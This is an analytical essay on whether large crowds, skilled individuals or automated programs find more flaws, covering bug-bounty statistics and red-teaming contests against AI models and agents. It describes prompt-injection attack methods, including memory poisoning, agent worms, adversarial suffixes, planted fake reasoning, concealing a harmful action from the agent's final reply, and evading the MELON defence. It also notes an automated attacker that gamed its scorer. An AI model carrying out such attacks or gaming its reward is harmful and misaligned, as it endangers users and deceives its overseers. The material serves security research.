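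Under the formula, a tester who has run 100,000 tests finds failures at a hundredth of the rate she did after 1,000. A newcomer testing an equally buggy area that nobody has touched would find them at the earlier rate. Brady and colleagues therefore advised companies to have different testers work at the same time instead of one after another.

In theory, variety among testers matters more than their number. Two testers who cover the same ground add to the same *t*, and the second gains little. The formula also describes tests that hit a bug by chance, whereas a bounty hunter looks for one on purpose. An expert may take an afternoon to find a flaw that only one random input in a billion would trigger, so rarity under random testing is a poor guide to how long a security flaw will stay hidden.

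### What 35 bounty programmes recorded

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory on the rewards and dates from 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, up to February 2016. It left out 45 other public programmes that didn't disclose detailed rewards, and HackerOne didn't say how many private programmes it ran.

They then fitted power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that having twice as many researchers goes with finding twice as many bugs, and a negative exponent means that one quantity falls as the other rises. The examples in the last column are calculated from the exponents.

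| Quantity | Fitted rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in a programme with *h* researchers | *h*^1.10 | Twice the researchers go with about 2.14 times the bugs |
| Discoveries per week, *t* weeks after launch | *t*^−0.40 | Week 52 has about a fifth of the discoveries of week 1 |
| One researcher's expected payoff in one programme at the *k*-th bug | *k*^−0.45 | The payoff at the tenth bug is about a third of that at the first |
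| One researcher's expected payoff across all programmes at the *k*-th bug | *k*^0.19 | The payoff at the tenth bug is about one and a half times that at the first |
| Total a programme has paid by the *k*-th bug | *k*^1.27 | Twice the bugs cost about 2.4 times the money |

The first rule is the most favourable to large crowds. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, programmes with more researchers received more bugs per researcher. A programme with 100 researchers would receive about 12.6 times as many bugs as one with ten.

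The decline after launch is an average, and some programmes did not follow it. Twitter received bugs at a nearly constant rate, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after it opened. The average decline is also slower than the *c*/*t* of Brady and colleagues, which would make the rate in week 52 about a fiftieth of the rate in week 1. But Brady and colleagues counted tests, while Maillart and colleagues counted weeks, and nobody knows how much testing took place each week. The rate may have fallen because the easy bugs had already been found or because researchers had left.

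A researcher's payoff depends on how often researchers reach a *k*-th bug in the same programme and how much they have earned in total by then. The frequency falls as *k*^−1.85, so it is about 1.4% as high for the tenth bug as for the first. Total earnings rise as *k*^1.40, so they are about 25 times as high by the tenth bug. The product of the two is therefore roughly 0.35 times as high at the tenth bug as at the first. Across all programmes, the same product rises slowly, so a researcher does better to move to another programme than to keep searching one company's software.

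Maillart and colleagues took this as support for the theory. In their account, each researcher brings certain skills to a program, finds the bugs that suit those skills, and then makes little further progress. They advised companies to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who had already done well. They also suggested that companies announce major changes to their code, because these changes give experienced testers new code to search.

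They criticised Uber on the same grounds, as it had designed its bounty in 2016 partly to identify people to hire. They argued that Uber treated researchers as substitutes, when a company needs researchers who complement each other. Selecting participants also costs money and shrinks the pool. If they are right, the vetted biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic give up some of the variety that a bounty exists to provide, whatever the programmes gain in safety.

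The researchers in these records also had limited time. In the paper's simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. New programmes therefore take some of their reports from older ones, so a company's results when few others run bounties may overstate what each company would get if they all ran one.

### Whether more people cause more finds

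The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, so it doesn't show what would happen if one programme doubled its crowd. A large website with weak security has many bugs, and word of easy rewards attracts researchers. A famous company attracts researchers who want its name on their record, and it probably has more software to search. In both cases the number of researchers and the number of bugs rise together even if an extra researcher adds very little.

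Maillart and colleagues' method of counting researchers probably also strengthens the relationship. Their data consist of rewards, so they seem to omit everyone who searched and found nothing. Each researcher in the data has at least one bug, so the number of bugs can't fall below the number of researchers. This pushes the exponent towards 1 regardless of any effect the crowd has. A company controls how many people it invites to a bounty, but most of them may never appear in such data. In Hack the Pentagon, fewer than one in five of those who signed up reported anything.

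The payoff curve doesn't clearly show that researchers run out of ideas either. If the frequency of reaching a *k*-th bug falls as *k*^−1.85, about 28% of people who find one bug in a programme find a second, while about 82% of those who find nine find a tenth. The chance of another find rises, probably because most people leave after one or two bugs while a few are skilled or persistent enough to continue. If everyone had a similar, limited stock of ideas, that chance should fall as they used it up. Individuals may still run out of ideas, but the differences between people would hide it.

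Both explanations favour opening the bounty widely at the start, but they imply different next steps. If every researcher soon stops finding bugs, the company should keep replacing them, as Maillart and colleagues advised. If a few people find many bugs each, the company should use the large crowd to identify them and then work hard to keep them.

A better test would randomly assign similar products to crowds of different sizes. Sridhar and Ng (2021) tried to estimate cause and effect from a large private set of HackerOne data. They used instrumental variables, a method that finds an outside influence on the supposed cause and measures what follows from that influence alone. They concluded that bounties are a cost-effective way for companies of all types to improve their security. This supports bounties in general but doesn't settle how large the crowd should be. Ng also worked for HackerOne,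 which sells bounty programs.

### Bugs that stayed hidden for years

Robert Glass, a veteran writer on software engineering, listed Linus's law among the fallacies in his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. Petersen explains in *Book Reviews Section* that Glass objected to the law because nobody had evidence for it. Glass wasn't arguing that open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is worse than other software. He also cited research on code reviews in which reviewers beyond the first two to four found additional bugs at a much lower rate.

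Those reviewers read the same code, often with the same questions in mind. Raymond's longer statement concerns testers and fellow developers, and a Microsoft commentary points out that it doesn't refer to visual inspection. People who use a program on different machines, for different purposes, put it into states that someone reading the code might never imagine. Glass's limit is therefore a stronger objection to the slogan about eyeballs than to the longer statement, and to a panel of code reviewers than to a bounty. His complaint about missing evidence was fair in 2003. The HackerOne records supply some evidence, but they don't show that crowds find almost every problem, because nobody knows how many bugs the 35 companies still had.

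Heartbleed became the best-known counterexample in 2014. This flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites, let attackers read data from a server's memory. Anyone could inspect the code, yet the flaw had been there for about two years. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said at a conference the following year that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking," according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

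Zemlin was probably right about the cause, but his defence changes the law. Raymond's version seemed to imply that any program with a large community would be safe, while Zemlin's covers only programs that people actually examine. No bug could disprove Zemlin's version if its defenders conclude from every old bug that too few people were looking. To test it, someone must count the people who searched, and preferably their hours, before knowing what they found. Anthropic's demonstration came close to this standard, but most bounty programs publish much less.

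Qu (2026) analysed 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that they had stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. Race conditions, which cause a failure only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted more than twice as long as other types. This fits the theory of Brady and colleagues, in which bugs with rare triggers survive longest. But the 2.1-year average is hard to reconcile with Raymond's word "quickly", and it leaves out the bugs that nobody has found yet.

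### Many hands and many eyes

Three studies in *Publications*, a list of papers by software engineers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared the number of people who worked on a file with its record of security flaws. In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability if nine or more developers had changed them than if fewer had.

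A follow-up study a year later added newer flaws in the Linux kernel and two other open-source projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability. The earlier study had a different threshold and a larger effect in the same direction.

These numbers damage the law less than they seem to, because Meneely and Williams counted people who changed the code. Every change can introduce a mistake, whereas a bounty hunter only tests the result. Microsoft's commentary notes that Raymond's claim already assumes that changes don't create problems faster than people solve them. Adding testers could therefore make a program safer even if adding editors made it less safe.

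The files also differ in other ways. Developers keep returning to code that is long, complicated or central to the system, and such code would probably have more flaws whoever worked on it. Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, used lines of code as a control in an earlier analysis of the kernel, but length is only one of these differences. Attackers and researchers may also search important files harder and so find more flaws in them. The exponent of 1.10 has the same weakness, but here it makes crowds look harmful.

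Meneely and Williams counted another result of the 2009 study in favour of Linus's law. Files that otherwise independent groups of developers had worked on were more likely to have a vulnerability, probably because people who don't normally work together are less likely to check each other's changes.

The third study is harder for supporters of crowds to dismiss, because it counted reviewers. In 2014 Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability that the reviews had missed, even after the researchers allowed for file size. The extra reviewers may not have caused this, since managers may ask more people to check risky files, but they didn't reduce the risk of a missed vulnerability to the level in other files.

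Reviewers' experience made more difference. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. A security flaw often looks like working code, so even ten reviewers may all approve it if none of them has seen that kind of flaw before.

### Paying skilled people to look

Heartbleed and the Chromium study both suggest that extra reviewers help when they know what to look for and have a reason to look. A bounty gives them a reason, and it also tends to select for skill, since people who find nothing earn nothing and will probably stop.

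Browser bounties give the best early evidence of what testing by a large crowd costs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the Chrome and Firefox programmes over about three years.

| Browser | Approximate cost | Bounties | Average cost per bounty | Share of patched vulnerabilities that came from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 | 28% |
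| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

Each programme cost about $190,000 a year and accounted for roughly a quarter of the patched vulnerabilities listed in its browser's security advisories. Finifter and colleagues judged both programmes better value than hiring full-time security researchers. According to SecurityWeek, they put the advantage at two to hundreds of times.

A range that wide depends heavily on its assumptions. The costs appear to include only rewards, but a company must also pay staff to read reports, including invalid ones. In Hack the Pentagon, the hackers received only about half of the money. If the browser programmes had similar overheads and the estimate left them out, the low end of the range would fall from a twofold advantage to none, though the high end would still be a large advantage. Salaried researchers also do work that a bounty doesn't buy, such as fixing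 flaws and designing software with fewer of them.

Bounties look cheap partly because the hunters absorb much of the cost. Finifter and colleagues found that the work typically paid less than a full-time job, and that most recipients in both programmes had received just one reward. A company with two or three salaried researchers could hardly reproduce a crowd in which many people each contribute a single bug. But three quarters of the patched vulnerabilities came from outside the bounty programmes, so neither browser could have relied on the crowd alone.

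Chrome's bounty program received more than twice as many paid reports as Firefox's for the same money. Chrome usually offered small rewards, with a chance of a large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome's pay scheme may have helped, but the products also differed. Firefox had many more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to its architecture.

A later change at Google allows a comparison within one programme. In July 2024, the company raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Its rewards had hardly changed since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Several of the researchers worked at Google. The paper counts confirmed vulnerabilities instead of raw reports,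 so worthless submissions couldn't inflate the result.

The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of roughly a third. Payments had risen much faster, and Wang and colleagues estimated that doubling the average payment would bring only about 20% more bugs. The number of top-tier bugs, the most valuable kind, rose far more sharply, from six in the 18 months before the change to 20 in the six months after it.

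The number of newcomers each month did not clearly rise, and most newcomers, before and after the change, never found a confirmed bug. The increase came largely from a small group of unusually productive new researchers, while earlier participants turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across bugs while doing other work and pay little attention to the size of the reward, whereas professionals compare programmes and go where the pay is best.

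Higher pay may not have caused all of the increase. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, and when Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared, though the increase in top-tier bugs remained. Two other Google programmes with unchanged reward tables had no significant rise, which makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation. But 20 bugs is a small number, and the researchers couldn't tell how many flaws there were to find in each period.

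If the higher rewards did cause the rise, Google got better results by attracting a few strong researchers, without noticeably enlarging the crowd. This weakens the case for size itself, though it doesn't show that Google could have done without the crowd. The productive newcomers entered through a programme open to anyone, and the study had no data on their backgrounds that could explain why they did so well.

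Wang and colleagues also could not say how many of the valuable bugs Google's own engineers and automated tools would have found anyway. Finding out would require comparing the bounty's finds with the company's internal security records. Without that comparison, we can count the bugs a company paid for, but we can't tell how much safer paying outsiders made it.

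## The case for human creativity

Google's higher rewards seem to have worked mainly by attracting a few unusually productive newcomers. Defenders of human-led testing would attribute their productivity to creativity, since a good tester thinks of attacks that nobody has written down and that no program can have copied.

Companies that sell access to testers, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have an obvious interest in this claim. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that runs public contests to attack AI models, advertises in *Test Safety at Scale* that "23,000+ people think differently than any internal team". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the claim more cautiously in *The Attacker Moves Second*, writing that attackers in computer security use automated tools, but that "the core contributor to new attacks remains human ingenuity". They make an exception for problems that amount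 to a simple search, such as cracking passwords. Most of these researchers work for AI developers or universities, though two belong to HackAPrompt and organised the human side of the study.

"Creativity" is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean that people invent new kinds of attack, choose targets nobody listed for them, or understand what a system is for and so notice when it goes wrong. Most of the available numbers come from contests, which mainly measure the narrower skill of carrying out a known kind of attack on a target the organisers chose.

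### Who found the main kinds of attack

The history of attacks on language models supports the claim about invention. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits two papers with setting out the difference between direct and indirect prompt injection. In 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro described direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions directly into the model's input. In 2023, Kai Greshake and five colleagues described indirect injection, the method used in the stranger's email to take over the hypothetical assistant. Other people may have noticed either attack before these papers formally described it.

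Greshake and colleagues saw that once a model reads websites and email for its user, an attacker no longer needs access to the model, because he can leave instructions where it will find them. This insight had little to do with wording. Later researchers applied the same attack elsewhere. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that injected instructions could be stored in ChatGPT's long-term memory and keep leaking data. That year Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a worm, an injection that spreads from one AI agent to the next. In each case someone looked at a new feature and worked out what an attacker could do with it.

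Human creativity also produced a class of attack that relies on computation. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an algorithm that computes a string of characters which, added to the end of a forbidden request, makes a model comply. People would be unlikely to write such strings themselves, but people designed the algorithm. They borrowed the idea from research on image recognition, where a small computed change to a picture can make a program mislabel it. The algorithm is also slow. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

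The history of image recognition weakens the case for human creativity. Algorithms that needed little compute soon broke defences far more reliably than any person could, and people only had to write the code. Nasr and colleagues think language models are different, at least for now, because small changes of wording have large and unpredictable effects, which makes it hard to design an efficient search for attacks.

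The history is also limited as evidence because people had no competition from software. No program in 2022 could have read about a new product and worked out an original way to abuse it. The record therefore shows that people can invent attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether current models can.

At least one advantage of human testers didn't last. In 2024, researchers found that people could defeat many defences by spreading a forbidden request over several messages, while the automated attackers of the time mostly relied on a single message. Gray Swan now sells an automated attacker, Shade, that also works over many messages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a test in which Shade could send up to 200 messages per scenario across several conversations.

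### Attacks on 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison of people and a program. They mainly wanted to show that researchers test their defences too gently. The inventor of a defence typically tries it against a fixed list of old attacks and reports that almost none work. A real attacker would study the result and try something else.

The researchers therefore attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt. In all of these methods, the attacker proposes an attack, sees how the target responds, keeps what looks promising and tries again. The study used four versions of this loop:

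- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that get closer to the goal.
- The search method keeps a pool of attacks, asks a language model to rewrite some of them in light of earlier results, and has another model score the attempts from 1 to 10.
- Human red teaming leaves all of this to people.

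The table shows the automated methods' best headline result against each kind of defence, measured as the share of test cases they broke.

| Kind of defence | Defences | How it should work | Test cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Added text reminds the model what to obey or refuse | Over 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
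| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | The system runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | 95% for MELON, every trial for Data Sentinel |

The results depended on the model as well as the defence. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in a fixed test, with or without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have called it secure. But the search broke the model in 75% of scenarios without a defence, and in between 47% and 81% with one.

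These results are a good reason to distrust fixed tests, but they don't show that people are better testers than programs, because the programs broke nearly everything too. The evidence about people comes from a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside the automated attacks.

### The human contest

More than 500 people joined the contest, which covered ten models and five of the defences. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent handles things like messages and travel bookings. Each challenge combined an ordinary task for the agent with a harmful action, and competitors wrote hidden text meant to trigger the action. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell competitors that a defence might be in place.

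A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place and $250 for seventh. The organisers also paid $200 on each challenge for the shortest successful attack, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize from the holder.

These rules encouraged competitors to keep attacking a scenario they had already broken, because they could still improve their score by cutting words. Many of their later failures were presumably attempts to find out how much they could cut. The share of submissions that worked is therefore a poor measure of a model's security or the competitors' skill.

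That share was 0.0% for some combinations of model and defence, which seems to contradict the study's claim that people broke every scenario in the comparison. This is probably because the study scored attacks in two ways. In the contest, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and finished its user's task. For the comparison with the automated search, Nasr and colleagues counted any attack that led to the harmful action, because the search had never had to meet the stricter condition.

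### People against the search on 29 scenarios

The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person broke each of them, while the search broke 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Supporters of human testing usually want to use the 100% figure, but this means comparing hundreds of people with one run of one program. How much of the gap comes from the number of tries is a separate statistical question. Nasr and colleagues expected the search to do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

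The comparison between individuals is fairer but very small. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios out of 29. The person who scored 75% was the best of three, and taking the best of three runs of the program would probably have raised its score too. People could spend as long as they liked on each scenario and may have given up early on some. On these numbers, a company that hired one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of getting someone better than the program.

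Other details favour the human participants. They had less information than the search, which received the filters' confidence scores after each attempt. They also tended to need fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Supporters of human creativity would expect it to run out of new approaches early, though a second run with a different starting pool might have produced different ones.

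The attacks on MELON make the difference between people and programs less clear. This defence runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request for a summary, and treats any action the agent takes both times as the result of an injection. Without a description of MELON, the search broke 76% of scenarios on one model. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description, it quickly wrote injections that took effect in only one of the two runs, and the share of broken scenarios rose to 95%. A person who found that gap after reading about a defence would get credit for creativity. Still, the researchers had chosen the target and explained how it worked.

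An automated attacker can also optimize for the wrong goal. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. That score didn't reflect StruQ's security. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand for such tricks, and human judges ruled on appeals in the contest when the automatic scoring failed. This is fairly good evidence that testing still needed people who understood what the scores were meant to measure. It's weaker evidence that testing needed people as attackers, because a competitor with $8,000 at stake might also exploit a bad scoring rule.

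In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that people were often more successful attackers than programs "at this moment in time". GPT-Red, an automated attacker, has since outperformed people.

### From DEF CON to contests on agents

Public contests provide far more data on human attackers, but they rarely include automated attackers for comparison. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON invited attendees to attack chatbots from several companies. The event showed that developers could safely let a large crowd attack their models, but its results mostly don't apply to current systems, which are much harder to trick and often act as agents.

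Gray Swan has run most of the large contests since then. By the company's count, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts on 25 models in its first contest, held in September and October 2024 with $40,000 in prizes. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, recalled that Chinese open-source models often failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break but usually failed within about a day, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

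The contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 targeted agents instead of chatbots. Competitors tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules, for instance by misusing their tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and more than 60,000 successes. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successes across 44 kinds of harmful behaviour and $171,800 in prize money. That is less than $3 per successful attack, though many of the successes probably repeated each other.

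Dziemian and colleagues analysed a smaller contest from late 2025 that dealt only with indirect prompt injection. It had $40,000 in prizes and 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. The user would then miss the deadline without suspecting an attack.

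The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. But they broke Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13 of them, or 35%.

These numbers come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Competitors could see the conversation before the injection, knew which action they had to trigger, and had a fixed place to put their text. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. Someone attacking a stranger's assistant would have to discover much of this alone, and supporters of human creativity say such discovery is part of the work people do best.

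### Old techniques and new ones

The contest data roughly show how inventive the successful attacks were. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the techniques in each submission and reduced the labels to 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning that the model might mistake for its own, worked in 4.3% of attempts. The next two were telling the model to suspend its safety checks, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. Researchers had already discussed both at length.

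Most winners seem to have succeeded with skilled variations on known ideas. The best strategy did only slightly better than the 3.2% average for all attempts, which suggests the choice of strategy mattered less than how well someone adapted it to the scenario.

However, the method may hide some inventions. The researchers began with nearly 1,000 clusters of techniques and merged them into 27. If a competitor had invented an entirely new technique, a language model would probably have grouped it with the most similar familiar ones. Prizes can also discourage invention, because someone paid per success has little reason to develop a risky new approach while an old one still works.

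### A few people behind many of the successes

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also found five universal attacks, meaning groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. Four people each wrote all the attacks in one of the four groups that spanned the most scenarios, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The most successful template told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. One person used it, with small changes, to break nine models in a total of 21 scenarios.

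This is the best evidence in the contest that individual ideas matter, but the method exaggerates how much. The researchers grouped attacks by similarity of wording, and people tend to reuse their own templates. If two competitors worded the same idea differently, their attacks could have ended up in different groups, or in none.

Gray Swan profiled one competitor in the 2025 agent challenge, Kameron, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He tied for first place with 924 unique successes and came fourth on speed, so at least four people had reached that number. They may well have been close to succeeding at every combination, since 22 models and 44 behaviours make 968. Gray Swan later hired Kameron to attack models.

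Skilled people matter most against the strongest models. Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of successful attacks and tried each one on the other models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the contest, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus. A developer with a well-protected model might therefore learn far more from one person who can break the hardest target than from a thousand easy successes against weaker models. The sample included only 44 attacks that beat Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

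That person may not be an obvious recruit. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models, whom a company recruiting security engineers would have missed.

### The 2026 contests

Gray Swan repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026. By early December it had run 19 contests in all and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The latest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. The table compares it with the two contests on agents.

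| Contest | Models ranked | Lowest success rate per attempt | Highest success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | 22 | 1.47% | 6.49% |
| Indirect injection, late 2025 | 13 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

The rates don't form a trend, because the scenarios, the rules and even the definition of an attempt changed between contests. But people still broke every ranked model in November 2026, when fixed tests had become much less informative. Reflection tried one standard injection 949 times on each of several models, and it never worked on two of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Reflection warns that this measures resistance to one attack, not to an attacker who adapts. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, argues in *Insights into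 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human contests are particularly useful for models that already withstand the known fixed attacks.

The most ambitious contest so far is Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which Gray Swan launched on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Competitors attacked agents running in the same software that customers use, and Gray Swan released new scenarios weekly until 2 November. This setup should test human skill better than a simplified simulation would, but the contest's results don't seem to have been published separately yet.

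It's also becoming less clear what counts as a human result. Gray Swan's rules require a person to drive each agent in a test, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. This is mainly a safety rule, and it doesn't obviously stop a competitor from asking a language model to draft a hundred variations of an attack. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues suspected that some entrants in their competition were submitting attacks with scripts. If the best entrants now work with AI tools, their success is a reason to keep people involved in testing, but it doesn't show what people can achieve alone.

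Gray Swan's tracker also lists 4,508 participants, 1,179 of whom broke a model at least once, and 5.7 million messages. These totals appear to describe Hazard Hunt, though the tracker doesn't confirm this. If they do, about three quarters of the entrants never broke a model, and the average entrant sent more than 1,200 messages in 12 days.

### Whether enough skilled people will keep coming

Fredrikson told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk. Tricking a chatbot once took little more than patience and skill with words. Attacking an agent may involve planting text on a website or an image in a forum, which takes more technical skill. About 15,000 people had joined the contest's online community. Fredrikson said the number hadn't fallen, but would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan.

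He still thinks an undergraduate with no technical training could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the company has added beginners' challenges and certificates. But he has a business reason to be optimistic about recruits. His remark about the shrinking pool is probably more reliable, because it doesn't help him sell contests.

Even a small pool of human testers can have a large effect if programs learn from them. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its contests, so Shade can try one competitor's idea on every new model. This gives developers a reason to pay for human ingenuity even when programs do most of the testing. It also means that each new technique gives people an advantage only until the next round of training, so they have to keep inventing new ones.

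Developers still pay for human testing. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection bought 1,500 hours of it from two outside firms, in addition to the tests with Shade. It used the failures the firms found in earlier rounds to train the model further. Reflection didn't report how many of those failures Shade would have found anyway, so its spending shows that it valued human testers but not how much they added.

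### Targets that nobody listed

The contests provide almost no evidence of how well people choose targets, because the organisers chose them. Open-ended work provides better examples. Nobody asked Rehberger to examine ChatGPT's memory in particular, and the entrants in Twitter's 2021 challenge had to decide which harms to look for. An automated attacker could have tried the cropping algorithm on photographs of people in turbans within seconds, but someone first had to realise that the test was worth running.

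Microsoft seems to expect this kind of knowledge to be useful. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an alliance of universities, independent researchers and regional experts to help the company find new risks in AI systems. Someone who knows a region's languages and politics may recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless to an engineer elsewhere. Language models also contain a good deal of knowledge about regional politics, so this advantage needs testing like the others.

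A proper test would give people and automated attackers the same unfamiliar product, with equal time and money and no list of targets. Independent judges would count the different kinds of flaw each side found, without knowing who had found them. Nasr and colleagues came closest to this, but they told both sides in advance which harmful action to aim for.

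## The case for automated testing

Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that people were often more successful attackers than programs. Nine months later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which Nasr co-authored, reported that an automated attacker built at OpenAI had clearly outperformed the competitors in a human contest.

An automated testing program may be worth running even if it is somewhat weaker than human testers, when each attempt costs a few cents and the developer can repeat the whole test after every change to a model. But research on ordinary software suggests that the cost of finding each new flaw rises steeply, even if each attempt is inexpensive.

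### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker repeats the loop that Nasr and colleagues used. It proposes an attack, tries it, scores the result and revises the attack. To test the email assistant, a program would put a message with hidden instructions in a test inbox, ask for a summary, check whether the assistant forwarded the invoice, and revise the message. The table shows how three common methods carry out these steps.

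| Method | Propose | Score | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Change earlier inputs at random | Check whether the software crashed or ran code that no earlier input had reached | Keep the inputs that reached new code and change those next |
| Guided search | A language model writes an attack | A judge, often another model, rates the target's response | The attacking model rewrites the attack in light of the response |
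| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes an attack | A judge decides how well it worked | Training alters the attacking model so that successful kinds of attack become more likely |

Fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many randomly changed inputs, needs no language model. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, which record the parts of a program's code that each input reaches. Most random changes achieve nothing, but when a changed input reaches a new branch of the code, the fuzzer saves it as a starting point for further changes, and so gradually gets deeper into the program. Google began fuzzing its own and other open-source software on more than 25,000 machines in December 2016. By the time Böhme and Falk wrote, it had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 other projects.

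Guided search relies mostly on a language model's judgement rather than chance. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes two versions. In iterative refinement, the attacking model reads the target's reply and rewrites its attack. Tree search develops several variants at once and drops the least promising. Neither requires access to the target's internal calculations, so an outsider can use either on a finished product.

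Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, a company that builds tools for such attacks. They argue that testers have spent more time assembling these searches than running them. Their agent takes a request in plain language, chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and writes the report. They say this cuts weeks of work to hours.

Reinforcement learning can improve the attacking model itself. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model at the chipmaker Nvidia. The model received a goal, such as getting the target to write malware, and produced an attack. A judge model then compared the target's answer with a checklist. The reward was lowest for output that contained no readable attack, slightly higher for a readable attack that failed, and much higher for one that worked. After training, the model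 was also better at pursuing goals it had never practised. Separate detection programs measured success on those goals, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy one judge.

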